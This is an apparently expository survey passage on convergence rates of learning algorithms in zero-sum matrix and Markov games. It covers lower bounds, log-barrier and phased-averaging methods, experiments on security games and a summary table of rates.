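The proof compares the game with ε = 0 to two games with ε = ±T^(−1/(2+p))/59. In round T of the game with ε = 0, the row player's strategy is on one particular side of 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. That side is wrong in one of the other two games, but the row player's observations there are so similar to those in the game with ε = 0 that its strategy is still on the wrong side with probability at least about 1/4. When it is, the row player's gap is at least |ε|/2.

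The constants in the lower bound are far from those of the known algorithms. With two actions per player and T = 10,000, the lower bound on the root-mean-square gap is 0.0004, while the gap for Uncoupled Regularized EXP3, the fixed-horizon regularised rule, is guaranteed to be at most 0.71. The exponents match, since the explore-or-exploit method attains t^(−1/(2+p)) for every p up to 2, apart from logarithmic factors.

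The exponent also depends on whether a high-probability guarantee covers each round separately or all rounds at once. Suppose synchronised players explored in 1% of rounds for ever and otherwise played their Exp3-IX averages. In any given late round, the gap would be of order t^(−1/2) with probability close to 99%, but in the exploration rounds their strategies might be far from equilibrium. A bound that holds in all rounds at once rules this out. The column player can then never stray further than the bound allows, so the information count gives an exponent of 1/4. In 2025 Fiegel and colleagues left open whether learners could reach t^(−1/4) in this stronger sense, and their log-barrier rule did so the following year.

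### What "unseen" means in the theorem

The proof assumes that neither player's strategy, including the column player's own, depends on which columns the column player drew. Both players may know the row player's actions, all the losses and a shared random number. An Exp3 player does use its own draws, because it credits each payoff to the action it took, so strictly the theorem does not cover two Exp3-type learners.

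The column player can learn about ε more easily than the row player can. When the row player plays both rows equally often, column 2 wins ε more per round than column 1, even at δ = 0. A column player who tracks its own results can find the sign of ε in about 1/ε² rounds. If it then shifts slightly toward one column, the payoffs of the two rows differ by 2δ/3, which the row player can notice in about 1/δ² rounds. When ε and δ are of order T^(−1/2), both steps fit into T rounds, up to constants, so the row player could learn the sign of ε without a large gap in any round.

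Fiegel and colleagues consider their assumption reasonable because the column player already knows its best strategy. No rule with a proven rate beats t^(−1/4) in every round by reacting to the player's own draws, and later papers treat that rate as optimal for uncoupled players. A proof that covers learners who react to their own draws would need a different argument.

### Seeing the opponent's actions

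A row player that sees the column player's action can keep a separate tally for each column. When it plays row 1 against column 1, its chance of losing is 2/3 − ε, whatever δ is. The column player can stay at 1/2 throughout, and each round still gives information of order ε². This removes the obstacle to a rate of t^(−1/2), at least in these games.

Hait and colleagues asked whether this holds in every matrix game. They point out that companies can see each other's prices and that a defender may see which targets an attacker probed. When one program chooses both actions, as when it picks two items for a user to compare, both are already known.

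The obvious method for players who see each other's actions is to estimate the matrix, play an equilibrium of the estimate, and mix in a share α of uniform play so that every pair of actions keeps coming up. With d actions each, a pair may come up with probability only (α/d)², so the error in its estimated entry after t rounds is about d/(α√t). The uniform play adds about α to the gap. Setting α = √d × t^(−1/4) balances these two errors and gives a gap of the same order. Players who use this method therefore converge no faster in t than players who never see each other's actions.

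For one learner facing fixed average payoffs, a better method is to discard actions as soon as the data show they cannot be best and explore evenly among the rest. In games this can fail, even when a pure equilibrium exists. In the 3 × 3 game used earlier to show the difficulty of non-strict pure equilibria, a rule that discards bad pairs soon drops row 2 with column 3 and row 3 with column 2, the only pairs that reveal the unknown ε.

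The players can still learn ε by randomising, while adding little to the gap. If the row player plays row 2 with probability 0.01 and row 1 otherwise, its strategy adds only 0.01 to the gap. The column player can split evenly between columns 1 and 3 without adding anything. The players then choose row 2 and column 3 together in one round out of 200 on average.

Hait and colleagues' algorithm, Phased Minimax Optimization with Log-Barrier Regularization, keeps rare actions alive in this way. It divides the game into epochs, each twice as long as the last. For each epoch s it does the following:

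1. It estimates each matrix entry by the average payoff of that pair of actions in the previous epoch.
2. It adds γₛ Σᵢ ln(1/xᵢ) to the row player's loss and subtracts γₛ Σⱼ ln(1/yⱼ), where γₛ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the epoch's length.
3. It finds the equilibrium of this regularised game, and the players use it for the whole epoch.

Both players have the same record of actions and payoffs, so each can do the calculation alone.

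The log-barrier works because its effect grows faster than the estimation error as an action becomes rare. Take any row i and column j to which the players might deviate. According to the estimated matrix, their combined gain from deviating is at most

2dγ − γ/xᵢ − γ/yⱼ.

Estimation error adds at most C/√xᵢ + C/√yⱼ, where C is of order d^(3/2)/√t up to logarithmic factors. For any probability p, the difference C/√p − γ/p is at most C²/(4γ). The true gap is therefore at most 2dγ + C²/(2γ). With γ of order d/√t, both terms are of order d²/√t.

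The remaining difficulty is that the estimates come from the previous epoch, when an action may have been much less likely to be played than it is now. Most of the proof shows that no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 16d from one epoch to the next. The final bound holds in all rounds at once with high probability.

Payoffs in matching pennies are not random, so the estimate is exact once all four pairs of coin faces have come up in an epoch. The players then use x = y = 1/2 throughout the next epoch. Games with random payoffs take longer. For a 2 × 2 game and a failure probability of 0.01, the proof's bound falls below the largest possible gap after about four million rounds, compared with about two billion for the log-barrier rule without observed actions.

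### The experiments on security games

Hait and colleagues tested the algorithm on two security games, in which a defender moves around a region that attackers threaten. They generated the games with a published benchmark that divides the region into a 7 × 7 grid and groups the valuable targets into six clusters. One game has five stationary attackers and a 61 × 21 payoff matrix, and the other has four stationary attackers and a 39 × 35 matrix. They ran each algorithm ten times per game, for 10 million rounds each time, and averaged the results.

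The five competing algorithms were the entropy-regularised rule of Cai and colleagues, their reduction with blocks, the explore-or-exploit method, the log-barrier rule for unseen opponents, and the mixture of an estimated equilibrium with uniform play. The new algorithm had a smaller gap than all of them in both games. From round 10,000 on, the gaps of most of the algorithms shrank at about the rate theory predicts.

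Only the uniform-play method also saw the opponent's actions, so most of the comparison reflects both that extra information and the quality of the algorithm. The test was also narrow, with two games from one generator, and Hait and colleagues tuned some algorithms' settings where theory did not fix them.

### The best rate for many actions

The bound of order d²/√t left open how the best achievable gap depends on the number of actions, d. If all the columns of a matrix are identical, the column player has no influence, and the row player faces an ordinary bandit problem with d actions. The row player needs on the order of d/ε² observations to find an action within ε of the best, so no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than order √(d/t).

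*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) gives a last-iterate convergence rate of √(d/t), up to logarithms, that holds with high probability in all rounds at once. With d = 50 actions per player, this improves on d²/√t by a factor of about 350, again ignoring logarithms. The number of operations per round is proportional to d, and the players do not need to estimate the matrix or solve a game.

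Like Cai and colleagues' reduction, the method plays an average of strategies that internal learners propose, so it has to turn payoffs against the opponent's average into payoffs against the latest proposal. Instead of subtracting successive averages, which magnifies the noise, the row player notes which column j came up and multiplies the payoff by

(probability of j in the column player's proposal) / (probability of j in its average).

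The row player knows both probabilities because it can run the column player's algorithm on the same record. Players who see each other's actions and know each other's rule can therefore compute each other's mixed strategies. They need no messages or shared random number, but they are coupled much more closely than two Exp3 players.

The ratio can be very large when a proposal favours an action that the average rarely uses. Zhang controls it by giving rounds with large ratios less weight in the average. The learners' update also multiplies each action's probability by its old average probability divided by its new one, which lowers the probability of actions proposed far above their average. This correction adds a negative term to the regret bound that is large enough to cancel the variance.

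The algorithm works in phases and aims to halve the gap in each. The average starts from the strategies that the previous phase produced, with a fixed weight τ₀, and the learners' proposals gradually join it. If the previous phase ended with a gap of at most e and the proposals have a total weight A so far, the gap is at most

(5/4) × eτ₀/(τ₀ + A).

The phase ends when A reaches 3τ₀. The gap never exceeds 5e/4 during the phase and is at most 5e/16 at the end. The starting weight is large to protect the players while the learners are still inaccurate. In a 2 × 2 game with a failure probability of 0.01, the first phase lasts more than seven million rounds, after which the gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.625, where the largest possible gap is 2.

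Zhang also derived a bound of order d²t^(−1/4) on the gap for the log-barrier rule for unseen opponents, where d is the number of actions and t is the number of rounds. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes on the order of d⁸/ε⁴ rounds, compared with d/ε² when the players see each other's actions.

### Expected payoffs and Markov games

The lower bound for unseen actions relies on noisy payoffs, whereas the players of Maiti and colleagues observe the exact expected loss L(x, y). In the 2 × 2 games above, a row player who plays row 1 with probability x would see

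L = 1/2 + δ[x(2/3 − 2ε) − 1/3].

If the column player keeps the same nonzero δ for two rounds, the row player can try two values of x and solve the two equations for δ and ε. This identifies the game however small δ is, so the argument for the t^(−1/4) rate fails.

Maiti and colleagues prove a convergence rate of t^(−1/4) for players who choose points from arbitrary bounded convex sets, as in pricing or routing. Their bound grows as the cube of the sets' dimensions and holds with high probability in all rounds. Dong and colleagues' earlier guarantee for this setting was of order T^(−1/6) and held only in expectation. Maiti and colleagues leave open the best possible rate and ask whether a simpler rule that updates in every round could converge.

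Markov games include matrix games as a special case, so the same lower bound holds in Markov games when players cannot see each other's actions, with the same caveat about their own draws. Zhang matches this bound up to logarithmic factors in the October 2026 paper on Markov games, provided that the expected time to travel between any two states is at most some number H. Earlier methods had reached t^(−1/8) for the last strategies of a run whose length is fixed in advance.

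Two kinds of error contribute to the gap. The strategies in each state may be far from equilibrium in that state's matrix game, and the players' estimates of future payoffs, which form part of that matrix, may be wrong. If the estimates change too quickly, the strategies cannot keep up with the changing equilibrium, and the matrix of a rarely visited state may change several times between visits. Zhang's players therefore wait until they have visited every state at least once before changing the estimates, and then change each one by a limited amount.

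This schedule also explains the exponent. Once the regularisation strength τ is small, it falls by a fraction of order τ⁴ after each such tour of the states, so it takes about τ^(−4) tours to reach a given τ. A tour lasts about H + 1 rounds, ignoring logarithms, so after t rounds τ is of order ((H + 1)/t)^(1/4), and the gap is proportional to τ. The bound depends much more on how much weight players give to later rounds than on the number of states, which enters only through H and logarithms. If players discount each later round by a factor of 0.9, the bound contains a factor of about 180, although the gap can be at most 10.

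The table compares the rates for zero-sum games. It omits logarithms and, except when actions are observed, the dependence on game size. Except for the bound for averages, every lower bound for unseen opponents assumes that nobody uses one player's draws.

| What each player sees | What the players share | Kind of guarantee | Best upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Nothing | Gap of the average strategies, high probability | t^(−1/2), Exp3-IX | t^(−1/2) |
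| Own payoff | Random number | Expected gap in each round | t^(−1/3), explore or exploit | t^(−1/3) |
| Own payoff | Random number | Root-mean-square gap in each round | t^(−1/4), explore or exploit | t^(−1/4) |
| Own payoff | Constants set beforehand | Gap in all rounds at once, high probability | t^(−1/4), log-barrier rule | t^(−1/4) |
| Own payoff and the state, in a Markov game | Common starting values | Gap in all rounds at once, high probability | t^(−1/4), if every state stays reachable | t^(−1/4) |
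| Expected loss of the chosen strategies | Timing of blocks | Gap in all rounds at once, high probability | t^(−1/4) | Open |
| Own payoff and the opponent's action | Record of play and the same algorithm | Gap in all rounds at once, high probability | √(d/t), phased averaging | √(d/t) |
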